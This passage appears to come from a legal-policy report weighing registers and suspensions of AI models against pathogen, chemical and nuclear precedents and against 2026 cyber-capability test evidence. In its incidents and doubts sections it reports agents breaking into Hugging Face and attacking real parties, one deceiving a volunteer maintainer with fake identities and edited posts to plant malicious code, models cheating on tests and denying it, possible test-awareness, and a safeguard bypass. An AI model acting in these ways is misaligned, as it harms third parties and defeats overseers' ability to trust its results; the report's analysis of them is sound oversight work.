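| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing the increases for anthrax and Ebola by the increase for this control leaves factors of about 3.7 and 1.5. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because funding for research on bioterrorism agents rose sharply after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives much more money may well produce fewer papers per dollar. Morse, who worked for one of the agencies behind the rules, adds that the study did not account for the type of research or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories.

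Dias and colleagues also found signs that the field was healthy. The number of papers grew, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, although many soon left. International collaboration declined in part of the anthrax research but grew in Ebola research. In interviews, scientists complained mainly of paperwork and slow transfers of samples.

Morse cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40 percent of these researchers said they had used research money to pay for security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4 percent agreed that the government should regulate the agents. Some of the people who pay for these controls therefore think they are worthwhile, which is useful evidence for the balancing step.

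The benefits of the select-agent rules are harder to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. As with airport screening, the absence of thefts could mean that the rules deter thieves or that few people try.

The study of anthrax and Ebola gives a reason for caution about AI rules that control the work itself. The example log requires no barriers, staff checks or permission to start, so it is closer to the 1997 duty to register transfers than to the later rules. Nobody seems to have measured the burden of that earlier duty.

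### American warrants for chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives international inspectors access to private chemical plants. A treaty does not remove an American company's constitutional rights, so in 1998 Congress provided for warrants in the law that carries out the Convention. That law, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, first requires officials to ask for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason".

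For a routine visit, officials then ask a judge for an administrative warrant, as in the *Camara* housing case. They must show that the plant is subject to routine inspection, state what the inspectors will look at, and show that they chose the site by the Convention's procedures, but they need no evidence of wrongdoing. Among plants handling the lowest-risk listed chemicals, inspectors choose at random, weighted by geography and by what each site makes. Most sites face no more than one routine visit a year, and Congress capped the national total for the lower-risk plants at 20.

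A challenge inspection starts with an accusation by another country. If the owner refuses the inspection, American officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. The President may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. These limits protect companies but weaken the Convention, because a foreign government with good reason for suspicion may not have evidence that satisfies an American judge.

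A law on data centre inspections could copy most of this, including the random selection and the annual cap. The rules protecting secrets would be harder to copy. Inspectors may not look at a chemical company's pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the Convention requires it. They can usually do without research data, because they are looking for a substance and can test for it. In an AI laboratory, inspectors may need the research data to tell how capable or dangerous a model is. The example log avoids this problem because it contains no research data.

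### What had already happened

| Control | Harm or warning before it | What officials can count | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards under the 1968 treaty | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | States, by treaty |
| Additional Protocol (1997) | Iraq's secret programme | Declared sites and equipment | States, by separate agreement |
| Registration of pathogen transfers (1997) | Harris's plague order | Shipments | Laboratories, by registering |
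| Registration of pathogen possession (2002) | The anthrax letters | Laboratories and people | Laboratories, by registering |
| Chemical inspections (1997) | Gas attacks in war and in Tokyo | Quantities of listed chemicals | States by treaty, owners unless a judge issues a warrant |

In every case, governments knew from experience that the material could kill large numbers of people. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown this for nuclear weapons more than 20 years before the treaty. Plague had killed about a quarter of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, so its danger was clear without Harris releasing any. Legislators still had to guess whether someone would misuse the material.

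Officials also gained stronger powers after existing ones had proved inadequate. The plague order led to a register of transfers, five deaths led to checks on individuals, and Iraq's deception led to short-notice visits. This is broadly what Alexy's second law of balancing requires.

None of these controls rested only on warning evidence. If AI evaluators showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the situation would be closer to 1995, when officials learned how easily a dangerous person could obtain plague. They responded by creating a register, and the logging duty is also a register. Deaths caused by an AI system would support rules more like those of 2002. But this history shows when governments chose to act, and does not prove that the law would have stopped them from acting sooner.

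Other governments also responded differently to the same threat. Germany passed no new biosecurity law after the anthrax letters, according to Morse. It treated bioterrorism mainly as a public health problem and relied on older safety laws, including a 1900 statute that required scientists working with dangerous pathogens to have a state licence. Opponents of a new AI register could cite Germany at the necessity step, although German law already controlled who could handle the pathogens.

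### Whether compute can be counted

Nuclear safeguards work partly because plutonium is rare, hard to make and easy to weigh. Pathogens are much harder to track by quantity. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* explains that a laboratory can grow a large amount from a small seed stock, and that most biological agents also exist in nature. Officials therefore register laboratories and people instead of measuring quantities. Scientific advances can also make the select-agent list outdated. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) points out that the rules on synthetic genetic material cover only whole genomes.

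Advanced AI chips resemble plutonium in that few companies can make them and officials can count them. A trained model is more like a pathogen, because anyone who has the file can copy it.

An authority could account for chip-hours much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and running at 40 percent of that speed. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A training run at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations needs about 6.9 million. If the provider can account for all but 200,000 chip-hours, the missing hours would cover less than 3 percent of such a run. On these figures, a large training run would be much harder to hide than a bomb's worth of plutonium in a big plant.

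But inspectors can weigh plutonium again next year, whereas a chip-hour leaves nothing to measure once it is over. Inspectors would have to trust the provider's records or have a monitoring device running at the time. The threshold is also less stable than the significant quantity. 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is now, but if algorithms keep improving at the estimated pace, a run one-sixteenth the size will do the same work after three years. That run would need about 430,000 chip-hours, so the same gap of 200,000 would be almost half of it.

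The comparison is even weaker when it comes to what the thresholds mean. Engineers can explain why a significant quantity of nuclear material might be enough for a bomb, but nobody can explain why 10²⁵ operations would be enough for a catastrophe. Most models above that level are lawful commercial products. An authority could point out that most plutonium under safeguards also stays in peaceful use, but everyone agrees on what that plutonium could do if someone diverted it.

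### Treaties, licences and consent

Governments accepted nuclear inspections in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. No comparable treaty covers AI. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, also accepted much less inspection than other countries. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including these two, have only voluntary agreements, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency's findings there cover selected facilities. Nuclear safeguards therefore offer little evidence that either country would accept full inspection of its most valuable technology. Chemical weapons inspections are a better precedent because both countries accepted them.

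A laboratory that registers to work with Ebola consents in a different sense, because it knows the conditions before it starts. But some laboratories already had listed pathogens when the rules took effect. Two scientists whom Morse cites suggested that many of these laboratories destroyed their collections instead of registering, although he says the evidence is incomplete. AI developers would be in a similar position under the logging duty, since they already train models without a licence. Their consent would be weak, and a court would do better to ask whether the law is proportionate than whether the customers agreed to it.

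### Drug rules or mass surveillance

The question became a public argument in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had worked on the plan, describes the proposed measures. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspections. Developers would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, software in the chips would let either government stop them from running.

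Alexander compares this with American rules on controlled drugs such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register, officials inspect them, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can search. Doctors and patients find the system extremely annoying and sometimes face shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He thinks chip rules would be easier to enforce because there are fewer factories and larger companies. The rules would not cover ordinary computers, since a single H100 chip costs about $40,000 and training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

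Critics called the plan authoritarian. The technology writer Ramez Naam acknowledged its good intentions but regarded superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as "a made up threat". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) does not endorse the plan, but responds to Naam that existing American policies violate the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments much more, and for worse reasons. Mowshowitz also accepts that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should reject the plan. The two sides therefore disagree more about the danger than about what registration involves, and the drug comparison cannot show how great the danger is.

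One of Alexander's readers made a more specific objection in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, predicting that chipmakers would design products just below any legal limit. Those products would become the cheapest way to train AI, regulators would extend the rules to cover them, and the cycle would repeat until the rules covered nearly every computer. Others replied that AI chips already differ measurably from gaming chips, and that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time. But Plan A does allow for some expansion. If the total power of consumer hardware were on course to double, the plan might cap sales or require chips that cannot train AI.

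The reply about arbitrary lines is right, but it does not answer the worry that the line will move. Regulators of controlled drugs also have to keep up with new drugs, but existing drugs do not become stronger every year. Alexander also acknowledges that banning cocaine led to armed raids and street searches. Pharmacy rules look mild partly because other officials deal with the illegal trade, and chip registration might need similar enforcement if smuggling became profitable. A commenter defending the plan under Mowshowitz's article gives about a 10 percent chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the whole deal would collapse or seriously weaken. Both figures come from the planners' own modelling.

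The drug comparison fits the example logging duty better than it fits Plan A, because the duty requires no off-switch, does not cover home computers, and sends the log to an authority instead of a public database. In a close American precedent, *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a New York register of everyone who received certain prescription drugs. The register had helped in only two investigations of patients in its first 20 months, but the justices thought the state could reasonably experiment. It held medical information about individuals, which is more sensitive than a company's compute use.

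New York, however, was responding to known drug abuse, and its list of drugs did not grow automatically. A logging statute could avoid automatic growth by fixing the threshold and requiring new evidence to justify any reduction. The two-year review of select agents is a workable model if the authority can also raise the threshold or remove customers whose training runs turn out to be harmless.

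## What evidence of dangerous AI capability can prove

To defend the example logging duty as necessary, an authority has to prove that an AI model can do something very dangerous, and that somebody would use it that way or the model would act that way without instructions. It also has to prove that the log would help officials prevent the harm, and that no less intrusive measure would do so equally well. By December 2026, researchers had published a great deal about what models can do, and there was some evidence of how people misuse them, but hardly any on whether a record of training runs would help.

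### Choosing a proportionate test

Mougan and colleagues apply proportionality to the tests, not to the monitoring of people who use compute, but their criteria are still useful to a judge deciding how much weight to give a test result. Several of the researchers work at the European Commission's AI Office, although they write in a personal capacity.

A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question, which depends on four criteria:

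- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human reactions.
- Sensitive: it picks up meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model succeeds nor so hard that none does.
- Specific: it measures abilities that matter for a particular route from the model to the harm.
- Rigorous: it meets the standards of measurement science, including validity and reliability.

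At the necessity step, the regulator rules out a test if another is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, staff time, computing power and intrusion on the developer's business, for example when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model. At the balancing step, the regulator chooses among the remaining tests, where a more informative test is always more burdensome. It considers how dangerous the model seems, how certain that assessment is, and how large the developer is.

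Mougan and colleagues' case study concerns an attacker who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. The HonestCyberEval test shows the model which pieces of code contain a planted flaw. It is cheap to run, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in practice, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to security professionals' work and requires evaluators to set up several systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. Any of the three tests can be necessary, because each provides a level of information that the other two cannot provide with less burden. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and use the others if there were signs of higher risk.

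The log is only partly comparable to the cheap first test in such a series, though supporters of the logging duty could describe it that way. Failing HonestCyberEval is good evidence that a model is harmless, whereas a small training run becomes weaker evidence of that every year as algorithms improve. The log also burdens customers, most of whom have done nothing to suggest danger, while a developer who must run CyberGym has a model that already looks risky.

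### Simulated attacks on company networks

The most detailed test evidence concerns cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called ranges, and tests whether advanced AI models can break into them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours, and in April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later version of the same model and for Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems.

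| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

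The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are not very realistic because the model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

Zero Energy, whose results the institute published in December 2026, is a harder test. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the model had no login details and a single goal, to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research network. The two Astra models, both from OpenAI, solved the range by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours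 and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The test still had gaps. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. The network again had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords and disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation,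 but notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A court could reasonably accept Zero Energy as proof that a model can take over a fairly secure network that no human is defending.

OpenAI reached its own conclusion about GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. Under its safety policy, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

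OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 recent flaws, and Astra clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also escaped the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside company that tests models on real software and hardware, reported large improvements on the company's easy, medium and hard challenges, but Astra solved none at the top level.

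### Biological weapons

The published evidence does not show a model guiding a novice through making a pathogen, as earlier sections supposed a test might. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it can help them achieve more than they could without it. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

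These two findings are compatible, because a model can help a capable group a good deal without enabling it to create a new kind of weapon. A judge who looked only at the threshold would miss the uplift. But a capable group is more likely than a novice working alone to be known to the intelligence services, so targeted surveillance is a more plausible alternative to a general log.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns novices to do laboratory work with or without AI. The only such trial used models from mid-2025 and found no significant uplift. Opponents of the duty can fairly cite it as the best available study of novices.

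A trial that finds "no significant uplift" may have missed a real one. If AI doubled the share of people who succeed from 5 to 10 percent, a trial with 100 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. The models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the 2026 models. An authority that wants to justify a measure by the danger from novices would do well to pay for such a trial.

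### Incidents outside the tests

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was running them in a hacking evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It believes the safeguards then on its released models would have prevented the attack.

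A second set of incidents took place at AISI itself between 25 and 28 July, when agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who approved changes, and when someone challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

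Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. That is 21 percent of runs, but it isn't a reliable rate of misbehaviour. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts left behind by an earlier agent, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual, because the institute had switched off safeguards and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The prompt named several systems as off limits, according to OpenAI, but it did not explain how agents could use the internet.

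It is uncertain how far the agent understood that its targets were real, according to a statement from the institute quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. This matters less in law than in judging the model's dispositions. A German authority does not have to prove bad intentions to show a concrete danger, and an agent that attacks a real hospital it believes is fictional is just as dangerous to the patients.

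There is also evidence that criminals deliberately misuse AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* reports that the Commission detected an attack on its systems on 22 October 2026 and took several applications offline. Its spokesman later described the attack as "AI generated" and carried out with a publicly available tool. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attack reportedly disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, an open-source hacking platform that connects to language models. The Canadian government has since reported being attacked too, according to the headline of Euronews' *Canadian government says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026).

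The July incidents show that agents may attack third parties without a malicious user, and the October attack shows that people will misuse AI tools if they can get them. A government can now support both claims with real events instead of theory. But none of these events came close to a catastrophe, and delayed payslips do not threaten the structures of a state in the sense of the CJEU's data retention cases. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed in October, since skilled hackers have long broken into government systems without it.

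### Reasons for doubt

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models. OpenAI decided both that Astra was at the Critical level and that its own safeguards were good enough for release. The danger rating deserves more trust than the judgment about safeguards, because a company that calls its model dangerous takes on expensive precautions and invites regulation, although it also advertises how powerful the model is. Companies have a commercial interest in finding their own safeguards sufficient, and the reported bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards is another reason for caution about such findings.

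Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI designed an evaluation in which a model could either solve a very hard task or break into the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. This could mean that Astra is better behaved, or that it recognised the test. In Astra's system card, OpenAI accepts that evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, limits what its alignment results show. Reading the model's written reasoning might reveal which explanation is right, but OpenAI says that auditors need techniques that go beyond this.

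Cheating inflates test results. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI examined five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. If a model passes by finding the answer file, the result doesn't prove that it can do the task, though it does show that the model will cheat, which a regulator may also want to know.

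How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. AISI and METR, a research non-profit, both estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes at a chosen success rate. Suppose a model's time horizon were 8 hours (one working day) if cheating counted as failure and 200 hours (five working weeks) if it counted as success. A government could then cite the higher figure and a company the lower one, both from the same experiment. Before accepting either figure, a judge should ask how the evaluators scored cheating and why.

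Good tests also quickly become too easy. AISI uses a set of shorter hacking tasks to measure progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. There were only six of the longest tasks, and the models succeeded at nearly all of them, even though AISI limited how much text they could process. AISI could therefore no longer tell how much harder a task they could manage, a loss of what Mougan and colleagues call sensitivity.

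A successful attack proves that a model has an ability, but a failed attack does not rule that ability out, because the next version, a larger budget or better software around the model might succeed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes a post in which AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" for this reason. Authorities can make the same argument against any reassuring result. A court should be wary when they do, because if a poor score never counts as evidence of safety, companies cannot answer the charge that their models are dangerous.

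Testing is also dangerous. After the July incidents, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It could resume most of the work only around 1 October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A regulator that orders more testing should count this risk among the burdens of that testing.

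### How far one result changes the probability

Because every test makes mistakes, a result changes the probability that a model is dangerous without settling it. Suppose 1 percent of models are dangerous, and a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe models. A flagged model is therefore dangerous with a probability of

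80 / (80 + 990) ≈ 7.5%

The test misses 20 dangerous models and correctly passes 8,910 safe ones, so the probability for a model that passes is

20 / (20 + 8,910) ≈ 0.2%

A company could truthfully tell a court that a flagged model is probably safe, and the authority could correctly reply that the result raised the estimated probability of danger more than sevenfold. The table shows how this probability changes with the assumptions.

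| Assumptions | Dangerous if flagged | Dangerous if passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% dangerous, test flags 80% of dangerous and 10% of safe models | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Same, but half the dangerous models it would have flagged hide their ability | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| 1% dangerous, cheap screening test flags 99% of dangerous and 40% of safe models | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 50% dangerous, test flags 80% of dangerous and 10% of safe models | 89% | 18% |

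If models can hide their capabilities, a pass offers little reassurance, because it lowers the probability only from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. Like HonestCyberEval in the case study, the screening test is much more informative when it is passed than when it is failed. The starting probability matters most. For hacking, 1 percent is now too low a starting point for models like Astra, but it may be too high for an unknown customer who has rented many chips.

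A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If a flagged model fails another test of the same quality, the probability that it is dangerous rises to about 39 percent. A second test by the same developer, using the same software and scoring method, would add much less.

These figures can also be applied to the earlier illustration, in which monitoring was worth its burden once the probability of catastrophe exceeded 1 in 2,000. If a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a safe one has none, the probability of catastrophe before any test is 1 in 10,000, which is too low to justify monitoring. If the test flags the model, the probability rises to about 1 in 1,300, which is high enough. If the model passes, it falls to about 1 in 45,000.

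In the illustration, one test result seems enough to justify the measure, but only on the assumption that monitoring would remove a fifth of the risk. If a log of training runs removed only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 1 in 100, and the probability of harm from even the flagged model would be far below that. Capability tests cannot show how much risk a log would remove, because they measure only the models.

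### From one model to every large user of compute

Proof that Astra can take over a network supports measures against Astra. The authority could require better safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or evaluate it under the AI Act. To log every customer who trains a large model, the authority also has to show that other developers will produce similar models and that it would not otherwise learn of them.

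There is good evidence that the ability will spread. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, GPT-5.5 did so soon after, and by December OpenAI had two models that could solve a much harder range. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, and the NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, as Help Net Security reports. An authority could use these results to argue, as in *Alpharma*, that tests of a few models are evidence about the whole class.

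It is much harder to show that the log would have helped with any of the known cases. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their models and gave AISI access for testing, so officials did not need a cloud provider to tell them who was training those models. The July incidents happened while developers and a government institute were running finished or nearly finished models, and a record of training runs does not show what an agent is doing on the internet. Whoever attacked the European Commission used software that connects to existing models, and may never have trained one.

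The size of a training run is also an imperfect guide to these abilities. Complete takeovers rose from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 between two versions of Mythos Preview. AISI found that the model kept improving as it processed more text during an attack, up to the limit of 100 million tokens, or pieces of words. Running a model with more computing power can therefore make it more dangerous without adding an entry to the log.

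The log would mainly be useful for finding a developer who secretly trains a powerful model on rented computers. Such a developer could exist and could cause great harm, but none of the evidence above concerns one. The authority still has only warning evidence about this developer, however impressive its tests of other companies' models are.

Logging would also burden developers of harmless models. Suppose the log lists 200 customers in a year, 1 percent of whom have dangerous models, and the authority tests all 200 models with the 80 percent test. The test would flag about 21 models, one or two of them dangerous. The developers of the other twenty or so would also face closer scrutiny. That may be acceptable if the scrutiny is another short test, but not if it is a suspension.

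Opponents will also point to milder measures that fit the evidence better. After its own incidents, AISI restricted internet access and added monitoring that can stop an agent during a test, and a law could require developers to do the same. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy by telling organisations to fix flaws within hours, remove unnecessary internet connections and keep tested backups. These steps also protect against human attackers and do not reveal anyone's business plans.

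The authority could answer that defence alone isn't equally effective. Haigh acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The argument is stronger for biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population against an unknown pathogen within hours. But if the authority rejects milder measures because of the biological risk, it needs test evidence about biology, and its best evidence is about hacking.

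The authority could get some of the missing proof through a modest inquiry. It could ask cloud providers how many training runs above the threshold they hosted last year, without asking for names, and compare the total with the runs that known developers have reported. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material in roughly this way. If providers counted 60 runs and developers had reported all 60, a permanent log would add little. If 15 of the runs had no known developer, the authority would have evidence of unreported runs that a log could help identify, and a reason to ask who those customers are.

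## Suspending an AI model or supplier: the findings US statutes require

Suspension is at the intrusive end of the range of measures because it stops a company's business before anyone has settled the facts, whereas an anonymous count of training runs would burden hardly anyone. In 2026 the US government twice used existing statutes this way against Anthropic, excluding it from military supply chains in March and issuing an order in June that made it withdraw two models. Those statutes require very different findings, and recent proposals would also require a finding that the danger is imminent.

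### The export-control letter of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic cannot reliably tell its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. They stayed offline until 1 July. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the military.

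The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity Commerce finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none of those letters was as broad as this one.

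The finding is easy to make because it only requires that an activity "may" involve such weapons. Commerce does not have to consider how likely a disaster is or whether a milder order would be enough. The Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the general statute under which American courts review agencies, although a company can still bring constitutional claims.

The Act less clearly covers people who only use a model. Export law best fits a control on the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who could help fix the problem. Commerce could arguably also control particular outputs, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as software for cyberattacks. Export controls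 have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably block the dangerous outputs.

The two sides disagreed about that. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before the release,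 and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

A successful bypass is test evidence, but it proves only that someone can get past a safeguard. The danger depends on what the model then produces and whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. If an attacker could get equal help from GPT-5.5, suspending Fable 5 would have removed little of the danger. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. It could defend this by arguing that only Anthropic had refused to fix a known flaw, but outsiders could not check that claim without seeing the evidence.

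The government had a good reason to keep the bypass method secret, because publishing it would help attackers, but that does not explain why it also withheld the legal basis. Just Security suggests that Commerce could have described the type of threat, the steps that would end the suspension and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness.

Export law was also poorly suited to the danger Sacks described. If the bypass gave anyone a working cyberweapon, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign criminal could. The order protected against misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users.

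### Two statutes, one necessity finding

The March dispute was about a supplier's usage restrictions, not a catastrophe. It matters here because both statutes require a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and two courts examined what the government must do to support such a finding.

Anthropic's terms prohibited the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. From autumn 2025, the department demanded the freedom to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not agree by 27 February 2026, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

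Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter "or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, maliciously alter "or otherwise manipulate" information technology. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in California and the section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

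Both statutes control what agencies buy and what contractors use in government work, and neither lets the government stop a company from selling to the public. The government later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She held in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that, even with maximum deference to the government, it had no "articulable basis" to suspect covert sabotage.

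The government's case relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department also tests each new version before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

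Lin accepted that a supplier could in theory do this, but so could many other software suppliers. Anthropic differed only in having questioned the department and criticised it in public, and Lin held that this does not make a company a potential saboteur. Her reasoning resembles the German order on the particle collider, in that a possible mechanism was not enough. She also required a reasoned account of why Anthropic would use it.

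Lin looked for evidence that officials had considered alternatives before deciding the measure was necessary. Hegseth had stated several times that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The statute also required him to tell congressional committees which alternatives he had considered and why they would not work, and his six identical letters did not do so. Lin pointed out that the department could have removed Claude through its ordinary purchasing powers, with Anthropic's help, and that ordinary rules on subcontractors appeared to address the remaining risk.

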